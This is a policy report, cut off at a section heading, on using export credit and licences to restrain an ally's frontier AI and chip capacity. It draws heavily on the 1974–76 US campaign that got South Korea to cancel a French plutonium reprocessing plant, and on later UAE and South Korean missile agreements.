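# Using export credit and export licences to restrain allied frontier AI and chip capacity

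## What export credits and export licences are, and how they become leverage

An export credit is a loan, guarantee or insurance policy from a government agency that helps a foreign buyer pay for the exporting country's goods. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad, sometimes with conditions on how the recipient uses it. Governments mostly use credit to help their exporters win orders, and licences to control who gets dangerous goods. Both can become leverage because a foreign government that badly wants the goods may accept terms that have little to do with the sale. In 1975, for example, the United States made credit for an American reactor in South Korea conditional on Seoul dropping its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have chemically separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. Similar tools now govern trade in the chips and machines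 behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A supplier country could in principle use them to press an ally to limit its own AI programme or chip factories.

### How an export credit works

The public body that gives such credit is called an export credit agency. More than 90 governments run at least 117 of them, according to the US Congressional Research Service's report *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026). The American agency is the Export-Import Bank, or EXIM.

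If a foreign utility signs a $1 billion contract for American equipment, EXIM can lend or guarantee up to 85% of the contract price, so the utility must pay at least $150 million in cash. With a direct loan, EXIM lends the other $850 million at a fixed interest rate and bears the loss if the utility stops paying. With a guarantee, a commercial bank lends the money, and EXIM promises to pay the bank the outstanding principal and interest if the utility defaults. With export credit insurance, the exporter or its bank gives the buyer time to pay, and EXIM compensates them if the buyer becomes insolvent or a war prevents payment. The OECD's *Export credits* classes guarantees and insurance as "pure cover" because a private lender provides the money. The full faith and credit of the US government backs all three products, so taxpayers bear the final risk.

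Buyers want official credit mainly because private lenders offer worse terms or none. UK Export Finance, the British agency, says it can usually support longer repayment periods than the commercial market. An OECD arrangement limits how generous official credit can be by setting minimum interest rates and maximum repayment terms. Its eleven participants include the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

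EXIM is a fairly small lender by these standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026) puts its approvals in fiscal year 2025 at $8.7 billion and ranks it seventh in the world for medium- and long-term credit, behind Italy, China and France among others. Its charter forbids it to refuse credit on non-financial or non-commercial grounds unless the president, after consulting Congress, determines that refusal would serve the national interest in areas such as terrorism, nuclear proliferation or human rights. A plutonium plant clearly falls within those areas, but the president would have to make a case that an ally's AI programme does. The charter expires on 31 December 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by the start of that month, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026).

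### How an export licence works

The American licensing system matters most for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains what can trigger the need for a licence. Often the trigger is the item. BIS's Commerce Control List includes advanced chips, and whether a listed item needs a licence depends partly on its destination. The trigger can also be the customer, because BIS keeps a separate Entity List of companies and institutions whose activities it considers contrary to US interests. The intended use can trigger the requirement even for goods on no list, such as ordinary equipment bound for a weapons programme.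 Some controls also cover services provided by American citizens and firms when no controlled goods change hands.

BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* limits an export licence to the items, end uses and parties in the application, and conditions can limit it further. The exporter must tell each party in writing which conditions apply to them. A BIS licence generally lasts four years, and the agency may revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. If the item later becomes exportable without a licence, the conditions lapse.

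Licence conditions bind the parties named in the licence, which are usually companies. A promise from a foreign government about its own national programme needs a separate agreement between governments, which the supplier government can seek by granting or withholding the licence.

BIS rules also cover some foreign-made items that contain more than a set share of US content, and some that are the "direct product" of US technology or software. In December 2024 BIS extended the direct product rule to certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any US-origin chip. It defined such chips so broadly that, as CSIS reads it, practically every chip in the world qualifies. A machine built abroad with parts bought abroad can therefore still need US permission. *Out of Control*, an article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, warns that this reach invites retaliation and gives foreign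 buyers a reason to avoid American technology.

A consent right is a supplier's legal right to approve or forbid later uses of what it supplied. In the classic example, US nuclear cooperation agreements require the partner to get American consent before it reprocesses fuel that came from the United States or passed through an American-supplied reactor. Chip rules have begun to work similarly. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, since November 2026, an operator abroad may need new BIS authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts selling their computing power to certain Chinese companies.

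Export credits and export licences give a supplier leverage at different times. A lender has the most leverage before it commits the money. Once the buyer has drawn the loan and installed the equipment, the lender depends on the buyer to repay. A licensing government keeps some leverage for as long as the buyer needs new chips or spare parts, and a consent right lasts for the term set in the underlying agreement.

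### Denial, diversion and restraint

The simplest way to use these powers is to deny supply. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of high-end AI chips to any entity operating in China. Its aim was to keep the chips from China, and it offered China no bargain.

A diversion condition lets a sale go ahead on terms that keep the goods, or access to them, from a third party. A current example is the November 2026 rule, which BIS (2026) said was meant to prevent the use of data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Such terms are routine. In 2014 BIS stopped writing several of them into individual licences, including the ban on re-export without permission, because the regulations already contained them (BIS, *Standard License Condition FAQs*).

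Under a restraint condition, the partner limits or gives up one of its own programmes, as South Korea did with its reprocessing plant. The rest of this report is about restraint conditions, which are much rarer than diversion conditions.

People confuse restrictions meant to keep technology from a third country with restrictions on the partner's own capacity, because both are addressed to a friendly government or its companies, often in the same negotiation, and both limit what the recipient may do. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the third country did not exist. A rule against renting chips to Chinese firms would then have no purpose, but a promise not to train models above a certain size would still bind the partner. The Dutch controls of 2023 on chipmaking equipment were of the first kind. The Netherlands agreed to require licences for exports of machines it had previously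 sold freely, at some cost to its own industry and under Chinese threats of retaliation, but it gave up only customers and kept all of its capacity to build the machines.

Side effects make it even harder to distinguish denial of supply from restraint. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis of the November rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts immediate disruption for advanced-chip designers based in Israel unless they already have approved status. That may well shrink Israel's industry, but Israel has not agreed to limit it. A quota on chip exports to an ally is likewise a partial denial of supply if the ally remains free to build the same capacity with chips from elsewhere. Restraint applies to the partner's programme wherever its supplies come from, which is why an American reactor loan could affect a French plant.

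Governments also trade access for things unconnected with security. According to Yu's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (2026), Washington eased chip sales to approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 and linked this to Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), another law firm's survey, describes a wider shift towards using export controls as a general instrument of foreign policy. That makes a bargain to restrain AI easier to imagine, though the Emirati deal funded an expansion of AI capacity on both sides.

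### The AI supply chain

A frontier model depends on a long chain of suppliers. One firm designs the chip, and a factory known as a fab makes it using machines from a handful of specialist equipment makers. A data centre operator installs thousands of these chips, and a developer uses their combined processing power, or compute, to train and run the model. CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches the final customer.

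| Stage | Main holders | Where a licence is needed | Where finance matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | US licence for advanced chips, depending on destination, customer and use | Little role for export credit |
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan and United States, with key components from Germany | US, Dutch and Japanese licences for advanced machines | Export credit can fund purchases of capital equipment |
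| Fab | Taiwan and South Korea for the most advanced chips | For equipment and parts going in, and for some advanced chips going out | A fab costs billions of dollars before it sells anything |
| Data centre | United States, with the Gulf and Southeast Asia growing | US licence for advanced chips and servers in many destinations | Heavy borrowing for buildings, power and chips |
| Model | United States, then China | No US control specific to model weights (a model's learned parameters) since November 2026 | Mostly indirect, through the cost of compute |

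The chip supply chain is most concentrated in equipment, where the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. An American threat to withhold chips therefore works differently on the Netherlands than on a country that only buys them.

Finance matters most when building data centres. Yu points out that a chip licence permits a purchase but does not connect a site to the grid or find a lender whose loan matches the customers' contracts. In Kenya, a $1 billion project involving Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 stalled over payment guarantees and the amount of power it would need. EXIM has entered this market in a small way, with a $66 million guarantee for a data centre in Côte d'Ivoire. Such sums matter little to a rich partner. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, closed a single fund in July 2026 at $49 billion,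 more than five times everything EXIM approved in fiscal year 2025. The countries best placed to build frontier AI are generally those that need export credit least, so export licences give more leverage over them than export credit does.

### Why a supplier might want an ally to hold back

A government's reasons for wanting an ally to hold back are not all equally good, and they are less obvious than its reasons for denying technology to a rival.

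Regional instability was a standard worry about plutonium. If one state acquired the means to make a bomb, its neighbours might feel they had to follow, even if that state had no intention of using it. An ally's AI programme could set off the same reaction, though a neighbour would find it harder to judge what a data centre is for. Theft and misuse are more concrete worries. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, reports the fear that a host government with physical access to a data centre could steal model weights, or seize the site as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Chinese spies might also find an easier target in the host country than in the United States.

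Another argument is that the race between the United States and China already gives both an incentive to cut corners on safety, and that each further country at the frontier would leave everyone less time for testing. Finally, the supplier has a commercial interest in keeping its lead, since it loses a customer when an ally makes its own chips and models. A partner will suspect this motive behind all the others, because a request made for safety would look much the same as one made for market share.

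These arguments apply only partly to close allies. Winter-Levy found that those who favour tight control would keep the technology within a small group of countries, including Britain, Australia, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Their worries about theft and seizure concern Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The case for restraining Japan or Britain rests mostly on racing, which depends on how many competitors are at the frontier rather than how trustworthy each one is.

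### The partner's case for its own capacity

A partner can object that it is being asked to give up what the supplier regards as the most important technology of the age while the supplier keeps developing it. Winter-Levy suggests that officials in the UAE and India may see access to models and compute as central to their countries' development, and could withdraw from cooperation on AI safety if Washington cut that access. Hosting the hardware is a poor substitute for a country having its own capacity. Yu argues that a country that provides the land, power and water for a data centre can end up as a landlord while foreign firms set the prices and data rules.

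Dependence is also risky because the supplier can change its policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, while adding new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the UAE. American export credit has been interrupted too. EXIM's board lacked a quorum for nearly four years from 2015, so the bank could not approve its larger long-term deals. A government planning its power grid or defences around foreign compute has reason to want its own reserve, much as countries short of oil once turned to nuclear power.

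The partner can also dispute the racing argument, which assumes that the leading country will use the time it gains to work on safety. An ally without a frontier programme can do little to hold the leader to that, whereas one with its own developers and compute can test the leader's claims and has more influence when governments negotiate limits.

Much of this would matter less if the partner could rely on getting the supplier's best chips and models in return for limiting its own capacity. But that assurance would have to come from a government whose ordinary export licences last four years and can be revoked without notice.

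## How the United States got South Korea to cancel a reprocessing plant, 1974–76

South Korea's plan for a plutonium plant grew out of doubts that the United States would keep its promise to defend it. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea, objected strongly. He had already seen the United States respond cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents, cites the historian Se Young Jang's view that the withdrawal was a major catalyst for Park's decision to seek the bomb. Park launched a secret weapons effort, the 890 Project, in the early 1970s. The collapse of South Vietnam in spring 1975 may well have strengthened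 his resolve.

Park needed a reprocessing plant to get plutonium for a bomb. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) uses Korean archives to trace the search for one. In January 1972 Korean officials approached two American companies and a Japanese one, but Washington objected. In May they turned to France, which had its own bomb and had stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The French atomic energy commission (CEA) agreed in October 1974 to provide the technology, and in April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles to build the plant.

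The plant was to be a small pilot project, which Seoul described as a training facility. American officials calculated that it could still produce 20 kg of plutonium if it ran for a year without interruption, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

American suspicions began with very little evidence. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. That November Winston Lord, head of the State Department's policy planning staff, co-signed a warning to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977, and that his government was negotiating for the French plant. If South Korea broke its safeguards, it could have weapons by 1980. A French diplomat confirmed the negotiations to an American official the same month. The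 National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part II* (2017) credits a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, with discovering the secret programme in early 1975. An interagency study that January estimated that South Korea might take up to ten years to acquire both the weapons and the missiles to carry them.

### What Washington could withhold

Park also wanted nuclear power, and for that he relied on American equipment and money. EXIM had asked Congress to consider its support for Kori-2, the country's second American reactor, which Westinghouse hoped to sell. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, which Philip Habib, George Vest and Lord sent to Kissinger in the summer of 1975, put that support at a $132 million loan and $117 million in guarantees. Habib, a former ambassador to Seoul, ran the State Department's East Asia bureau, and Vest ran its politico-military bureau. All three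 men expected Congress to reject the financing unless Korea gave up the reprocessing plant.

Cancelling the plant would cost little compared with the American package. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum that National Security Council aides Lodal and Elliott wrote that July, put the French firm's spending so far at $4 million, about a sixtieth of the package. The comparison overstates American leverage, because Korea would have had to repay the loan and stood to lose only the reactor and the favourable terms. Even so, State Department officials did not expect the cancellation costs to be a serious obstacle.

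The United States also interpreted its nuclear cooperation agreement with South Korea as giving it a right of consent over reprocessing. Choi and Lee treat that restriction as an established part of the agreement, but the officials who had to rely on it were less sure. Lodal and Elliott called it "our tortured interpretation" when they reported that Seoul had just accepted it. The State Department used the fuel licence for South Korea's first reactor, Kori-1, as leverage. The reactor was due to receive fuel in August, and the department planned to recommend the licence once Korea had confirmed the American interpretation.

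This veto could restrict what went into the French plant, but it could not stop Korea from building it. Korea might later find fuel elsewhere, perhaps from French reactors, though Canada made this less likely by insisting on a similar right over the fuel used in the reactors it was selling Korea. The United States could, however, make its credit conditional on Korea giving up the plant, whoever supplied the fuel.

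### The first requests and refusals

In March 1975 the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that the aim was to inhibit any Korean development of a nuclear explosive "to the fullest possible extent". The department planned to establish its legal rights and consult the other suppliers before raising the French reprocessing plant with the South Korean government, although Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, had advised a more direct approach.

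The suppliers were helpful. At talks in London, Bertrand Goldschmidt, who represented France on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object if Korea cancelled, provided Saint-Gobain recovered its termination costs. France had not offered to cancel the contract itself, however. The Canadians shared the American concern and favoured a parallel approach to Seoul.

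Kissinger still hesitated. When he turned down the State Department's first proposal in July, his officials guessed that he thought it put undue pressure on an already uncertain ally. Lodal and Elliott told him that even if Korea dropped this plant, it would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb, and it could go to another supplier or eventually build a plant itself. They also said that France and West Germany were resisting strict rules on reprocessing exports, so Washington would be asking more of Korea than the suppliers were likely to ask of anyone else. They offered him the alternative of relying on the NPT, IAEA inspections and whatever the suppliers agreed.

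Habib and colleagues had considered a gentler and a harsher approach. The gentler one was to rely on the veto alone, but that would leave Korea free to build the plant, and Westinghouse would probably lose its sale as well, given the mood in Congress. The harsher one was to ask Korea to promise never to build any national reprocessing plant, and to threaten to oppose further reactor sales if it built this one. They thought that unnecessary for the moment and possibly counterproductive. They thought a simple request had a reasonably good chance of working, since Korea appeared to care more about nuclear power than about reprocessing and had recently yielded on both the NPT and the American veto.

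Kissinger agreed in August. Sneider was to ask Seoul to cancel the plant and warn that Congress would probably reject the Kori-2 financing otherwise. He could offer American support for a shared reprocessing plant in East Asia if countries in the region wanted one. The State Department intended any such plant to be outside Korea, but Sneider was not to say so yet.

The science minister, Choe Hyung-sup, told Sneider that he was surprised by the request and that the plant was a "learning tool". Scientists at Korea's atomic energy institute asked whether the United States could really keep their country out of a legitimate part of the nuclear business, and said they would welcome having Americans there who could see that they were not cheating.

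By 4 September Sneider was somewhat less keen on a direct approach than before. He told the State Department (1975) that the deputy prime minister had warned him of a very serious confrontation with Park if the Americans persisted. Senior officials were so afraid of Park's reaction that they had not yet told Park about the request. Sneider thought the United States could monitor the plant and would have other chances to stop a weapons programme, and he wanted to look for a compromise.

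Four days later the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused the request, saying that Korea could not cancel and keep its credibility with France. Sneider replied that Korea was now endangering the Kori-2 loan and perhaps future American support for its nuclear energy programme. In Washington the following month, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll challenged the Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, who had claimed that the plant was too small for weapons. When the Americans gave their figure of 20 kg a year, Hahm admitted that the point was "devastating" and that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted. But Hahm could not make that decision, and on 23 October Lho refused again.

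### The comparison with Japan

Korean officials' most frequent complaint was that the United States had not objected to reprocessing in Japan. Japan was buying a much larger French plant and had not yet completed its entry into the NPT, whereas South Korea had joined the treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards on its own small plant. Korean officials asked why Washington was singling them out, and Choe took the American request as a sign of distrust. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

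American officials gave several reasons for treating South Korea differently from Japan. They said Japan had made its plans years earlier, when studies of reprocessing were more optimistic, and had a much bigger nuclear industry to serve. They also told the Koreans that a national plant would be expensive and risky, and would bring little commercial benefit to a country like theirs. But Japan's head start did not give it a better right to reprocess, and a poor investment would ordinarily be Korea's own business. The argument from geography was stronger. Sneider told Lho that Japan did not border the demilitarised zone, and that the United States had to consider how China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react to plutonium production on the peninsula.

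The Koreans had also offered to let American inspectors into the plant, which was their most substantial concession. Myron Kratzer, the State Department's acting head of scientific affairs, told a visiting Korean official that the quality of safeguards was not the basic concern. The United States objected to having a plutonium facility in South Korea at all. No inspection arrangement could meet that objection, so the offer did not change the American position.

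The most important difference from Japan was that American intelligence agencies had concluded that Park was running a secret weapons programme. The Americans did not want to reveal the evidence, so Sneider had to argue about economics and regional stability with officials who kept assuring him of their peaceful intentions. This made it harder to defend the discrimination the South Koreans resented.

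### The options memorandum of 18 November

After the second refusal, French and Korean officials exchanged visits to discuss the sale of two reactors. This worried the State Department because French reactors could displace American ones and France was unlikely to stop Korea from reprocessing their fuel in a French plant. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, set out Kissinger's options.

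He could accept the plant and try to limit the danger. Americans would have access to it during construction and operation, unless France's continued involvement made that unnecessary. The United States could buy any plutonium the plant produced, and Korea would get it back only in finished fuel rods. Korea could process and accumulate only limited amounts of plutonium. These terms would considerably restrict what Korea could do, and might reassure some members of Congress. If Seoul agreed to them, the administration would go ahead with the $249 million request.

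But Korea would still have a plutonium plant and could abandon the limits later. American inspectors would have to vouch for a programme that their own government distrusted. Habib and Lord recalled that Israel had restricted American inspections of its reactor at Dimona until the United States gave them up, although those inspections had been improvised after the fact. They also feared that the United States might have to keep troops in Korea to hold Park to the agreement, because only the American defence commitment would deter him from breaking it.

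Sneider preferred a moratorium of two or three years. He would meet Park in person, discuss Park's fears about American protection and at least hint that the pause did not rule out a nuclear weapons option later. This would address the reason Park wanted a bomb and spare him a complete retreat. Habib and Lord rejected it because the United States would seem to condone a Korean weapons plan, contrary at least to the spirit of its own NPT obligations. Park might also use the threat of a bomb to stop American troop withdrawals, and it would be hard to persuade Congress that a short pause justified the loan.

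A five-year moratorium without any comment on weapons avoided most of those problems. It would probably have delayed a Korean bomb from the early to the mid-1980s and given Washington time to work on a regional reprocessing plant. But Park would have been hard to persuade, since the moratorium offered him little and would have set back his weapons programme. He might have agreed only if the United States promised not to object when the five years were up. Korea would then have had full American nuclear cooperation during the moratorium and could have built the plant afterwards.

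Habib and Lord recommended stronger opposition. They wanted Sneider to tell Seoul that the administration itself would withdraw the Kori-2 request if the plant went ahead. In August he had only been able to predict that Congress would reject it. He would also confirm that Korea could not reprocess American fuel and warn that future nuclear cooperation between the two governments was at risk. The United States would still honour its existing contracts, including fuel for Kori-1 and Kori-2, and would not stop all private nuclear trade. Washington would also ask Canada to press Seoul, and would tell France of its conclusion that Park had a covert weapons programme, hoping that France would keep delaying the contract.

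This option was based on a judgement that Seoul was partly bluffing and expected Washington to give way. If pressure didn't get the plant cancelled, it might still delay it or lead to better constraints. The main danger was that Korea would buy from France instead, and the United States would lose both leverage and business. Seoul could also accuse the United States of violating the NPT, which protects members' access to peaceful nuclear technology. Most of the arguments had also been tried already.

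Kissinger could go further and ask France to cancel. France had already stopped a reprocessing deal with Taiwan for political reasons, and some French officials were uneasy about the Korean one. But if France cancelled, it might lose its reactor sales to Korea, and it would be acting on American intelligence that Washington was unwilling to document. The request might also look like an admission of weakness, because the United States had far more influence in Seoul than France did.

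The bureaus disagreed about how to proceed. Habib's bureau wanted to start with the prime minister, so that Park could change his mind without a public retreat, and to ask France to cancel too. Vest's bureau wanted to go straight to Park because leaving him room to retreat had failed twice, and more meetings with his subordinates would only suggest that the Americans were not serious. Kratzer's bureau was willing to let Korea keep the plant under strict constraints. Park might not yet have firmly decided to build weapons, and Kratzer's officials doubted how far the United States could legitimately press an NPT member to give up a small plant that looked consistent with peaceful use. The department's intelligence bureau replied that Korea needed the plant whether it meant to build a bomb now or only to be able to build one quickly.

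On 2 December Kissinger, who was in China with President Ford, chose to oppose the plant more strongly. Sneider would approach the prime minister first and Park if necessary. Kissinger held off on the moratorium until he could see how those approaches went.

### From the December approach to the cancellation

According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of a 10 December cable, Sneider told the deputy prime minister that buying the plant would have "very adverse implications". Soon afterwards, a Korean vice minister asked for details of the additional nuclear help Washington was offering. The State Department thought Seoul might be reconsidering, but also that it might be trying to draw the Americans into long negotiations while merely deferring the plant.

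The State Department replied with an instruction on 19 December, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), which made cancellation the condition for detailed talks. If Korea cancelled, the United States would discuss a commercial plant for making reactor fuel, among other things. If Korea did not give a positive answer, Sneider was to see Park as soon as possible. The instruction left room for a face-saving concession if Korea's leaders needed one. The department also told Sneider that French companies should remain free to sell Korea reactors and fuel plants, because France was cooperating and must not suspect that Washington wanted its business.

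By 14 January the Korean position had shifted considerably. Sneider reported to the State Department (1976) that Deputy Prime Minister Nam said his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its decision. Nam said Choe had recognised that national reprocessing was prohibitively expensive, but Seoul still wanted assurances about what the United States would do in return. Nam asked for more time and expected more than one round of talks. Sneider told him that the American delegation due on 22 January should give Korea enough to cancel immediately, and that there would be no follow-up talks until Korea had cancelled.

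Nam's main worry that day was Canada. Its reactor agreement was due to be signed by 26 January, and the Canadians had become much more concerned about the French plant. Nam warned that Park's office would blame the United States if they refused to sign. Sneider denied that Canada was acting under American pressure and suggested that the simplest solution was to cancel the French contract.

South Korea cancelled the reprocessing contract later that month. Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister, Alan MacEachen, agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow" to South Korea's nuclear plans, according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. They were too optimistic, because the wider weapons programme outlasted the contract.

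### What caused the cancellation

Between the October refusal and Nam's conversation with Sneider, Washington hardened its position on the loan, offered more nuclear help and warned of wider damage to the relationship, while France and Canada held back their agreements. All this happened within about twelve weeks, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which pressure mattered most. Korean evidence of Park's reasoning is also scarce. Burr notes that South Korean records of Park's nuclear decisions may not exist, and that nobody is sure what happened to his papers after his assassination in 1979. As of 2017, the American records of some key meetings that winter were still partly or wholly closed.

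American officials had expected the economic stakes to persuade Seoul, but it refused twice after Sneider raised the Kori-2 loan. The threat became more credible in December, when the administration itself was ready to withdraw the request. Korean leaders could have hoped that a friendly administration would eventually win Congress over, but that was less likely once the administration had joined the opposition. Even then, much depended on whether Korea could get what it needed from France.

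Choi and Lee put most weight on France's role. The CEA and the Gaullists in the French government wanted to go ahead with the plant, while President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and nuclear technology and was wary of spreading reprocessing. He did not want to be seen cancelling a contract under American orders, so he delayed approval and asked Ford to get Korea to withdraw. When a Korean atomic energy official met representatives of the French builder between 10 and 12 December, they told him that Giscard was withholding authorisation because he was not sure Korea's purpose was peaceful. Korea sent further assurances, but Giscard still did not approve the contract.

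That conversation is strong evidence because a Korean official reported it in a letter to his own minister, which shows that Seoul knew of the French delay a month before Nam signalled a retreat. Giscard's doubts also closely resemble what the State Department had planned to tell Paris about Park's weapons programme. It is harder to establish how much American technology influenced Giscard's decision. Choi and Lee show that he wanted missile assistance, but also that help Ford had approved in June was still waiting for Congress. France had told Washington months earlier that it would not mind losing the sale if someone covered the costs, so it may not have needed much inducement.

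Korea might have been able to manage without the American credit if France had built the plant and sold it reactors on good terms. Once Giscard stopped the plant, Seoul would have lost Kori-2, and perhaps its Canadian reactor, by holding out for something it could not get. Nam's anxiety about the Canadian deadline suggests that this was a real concern in January. French cooperation with Washington therefore probably made the credit much more effective as leverage than it had been in September. Choi and Lee go further, concluding that Korea gave up when it became clear that France would not fulfil the contract.

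The promise of nuclear help seems to have affected the timing and terms of the decision more than the decision itself. Choi (2014) argues in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* that Seoul used its young nuclear programme as leverage. He and Lee later wrote that Park's government had signalled its willingness to stop before January but held out for compensation. The vice minister's questions and Nam's request for assurances fit this account well. If Seoul was trading the plant for compensation, however, it did not get much. American and Korean officials held working talks on further support in February and June 1976, but no talks followed on revising the nuclear agreement that Korea found so restrictive.

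It is less clear whether the United States used the alliance as a threat. Habib and Lord's plan explicitly excluded threats to the political and security relationship, but their talking points had Sneider say that a Korean ability to separate plutonium "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". The instruction of 19 December was vaguer, saying that Korea would put the two countries' "mutuality of interest" at risk. In the documents released from these two months, the Americans predicted that the plant would harm the alliance but did not say that they would withdraw troops or protection if Korea built it. The South Korean government depended on American soldiers and may not have found that distinction reassuring. Lodal and Elliott had complained in an earlier memorandum that the State Department was simply assuming it could keep the defence relationship separate from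 the dispute.

Some accounts describe an explicit threat. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* says the United States threatened to rupture the alliance if Seoul did not stop, "especially in the post-1975 period". That dating makes it weak evidence of why Park acted in January 1976. The CIA concluded in a 1978 report, summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, that he ended the French negotiations to avoid friction in the alliance. He could have had that motive without being threatened, as long as he could see how strongly Washington felt.

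Other historians give the alliance a more positive role. Choi and Lee find that earlier work most often explains that Seoul gave way after Ford strengthened the security guarantee and promised to keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in Korea, while also trying to impose sanctions. The political scientist Etel Solingen instead emphasises trade, arguing that South Korea depended on a world market led by the United States and that a bomb was not worth the risk of losing access to it. Both explanations help explain why Park eventually yielded, but he had already depended on American protection and markets throughout the autumn, when his government was still refusing.

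## Deciding what the partner is asked to give up

A supplier that wants an ally to limit a technology must decide how much to ask for. The largest request is that the partner give up the technology permanently. A numerical cap lets the partner keep it up to an agreed size, and a moratorium stops it for a fixed time. The supplier can also ask the partner to use a shared or foreign-run facility instead of a national one, or to keep its own facility and let inspectors in. These requests run roughly from most to least demanding, though a very low cap can restrain a partner more than a ban it can easily leave. American officials weighed versions of all of them over South Korea's plutonium plant in 1975.

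The United States later reached agreements with Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates that restrained each country in a different way. Their terms show which restraints a supplier can obtain and how long they last.

### The UAE's renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing

In 2009 the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, as part of an agreement that made American nuclear trade possible. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most readily, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. No earlier American partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type, according to the president's message in the U.S. Congress's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009).

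Two of the articles show how a consent right differs from a restraint condition. Article 6 contains the usual American consent right, which covers only material linked to American supplies. Article 7 is a restraint condition that bars the UAE from having any plant for enrichment, reprocessing, or making heavy water or plutonium fuel. If France supplied the UAE with such a plant and it handled only French material, it would comply with Article 6 but break Article 7.

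Critics nevertheless pointed out, the Arms Control Association reported, that the restriction did not apply to other potential suppliers such as France. If a French company had built such a plant, Washington would have had remedies only against the UAE. The United States could have stopped cooperation, ended the agreement on 90 days' notice and demanded the return of what it had supplied, but it would have had to pay fair market value for what was returned.

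The renunciation is not necessarily permanent. The agreement lasts 30 years, but Article 7 continues after that for as long as American-supplied material or equipment remains in the country and is usable for nuclear work. The two governments can also change the terms at any time if both agree.

The UAE gave up little that it wanted. It had already announced in 2008 that it would buy its fuel abroad and forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The UAE and the United States then reopened the agreement they had signed in January 2009, mainly to make that policy legally binding. In return, the United States agreed to try to secure the UAE's fuel supply and approved in advance the shipment of used fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing. The revised agreement is a useful model for drafting a promise to forgo a technology, but it is weak evidence that a supplier can get that promise from a country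 that, like South Korea in its own negotiations, wants the technology.

### The limits on South Korean missiles

In 1979, three years after it cancelled the French plant, South Korea agreed to limit its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 km and a payload of 500 kg in return for American missile technology (Defense News, *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea ending range and warhead limits*, 2021). The Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) explains that the main purpose was to build confidence that South Korea could not make a plausible means of delivering a nuclear weapon.

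The limits on the range and payload of South Korea's missiles depended on each other, because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. In 2017, alarmed by North Korea's progress, the United States and South Korea removed the payload limit but kept the range limit, which by then was 800 km. South Korea then tested the Hyunmoo-4, which reportedly carries 2,000 kg over that distance. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that it would fly more than 1,000 km with half the load. South Korea had therefore complied with the range limit while building a missile that could exceed it with a lighter warhead.

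The allies also loosened the limits as the North Korean threat grew. In 1979 North Korea had not yet flight-tested a Scud missile. The allies raised the permitted range to 300 km in 2001, when South Korea was joining a group of states that restrict missile exports, and to 800 km in 2012, after North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship and shelled an island. Kim (2021) reported in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* that they abolished the guidelines in May 2021.

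South Korea's civilian rocket work suffered too. The 2001 terms let the country develop civilian rockets of any range, according to the Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* (2001). But restrictions on solid fuel, which suits both small satellite launchers and missiles, stayed in place until 2020. Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* calls these restrictions shackles on the country's space programme.

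### The compromise over Japan's Tokai plant

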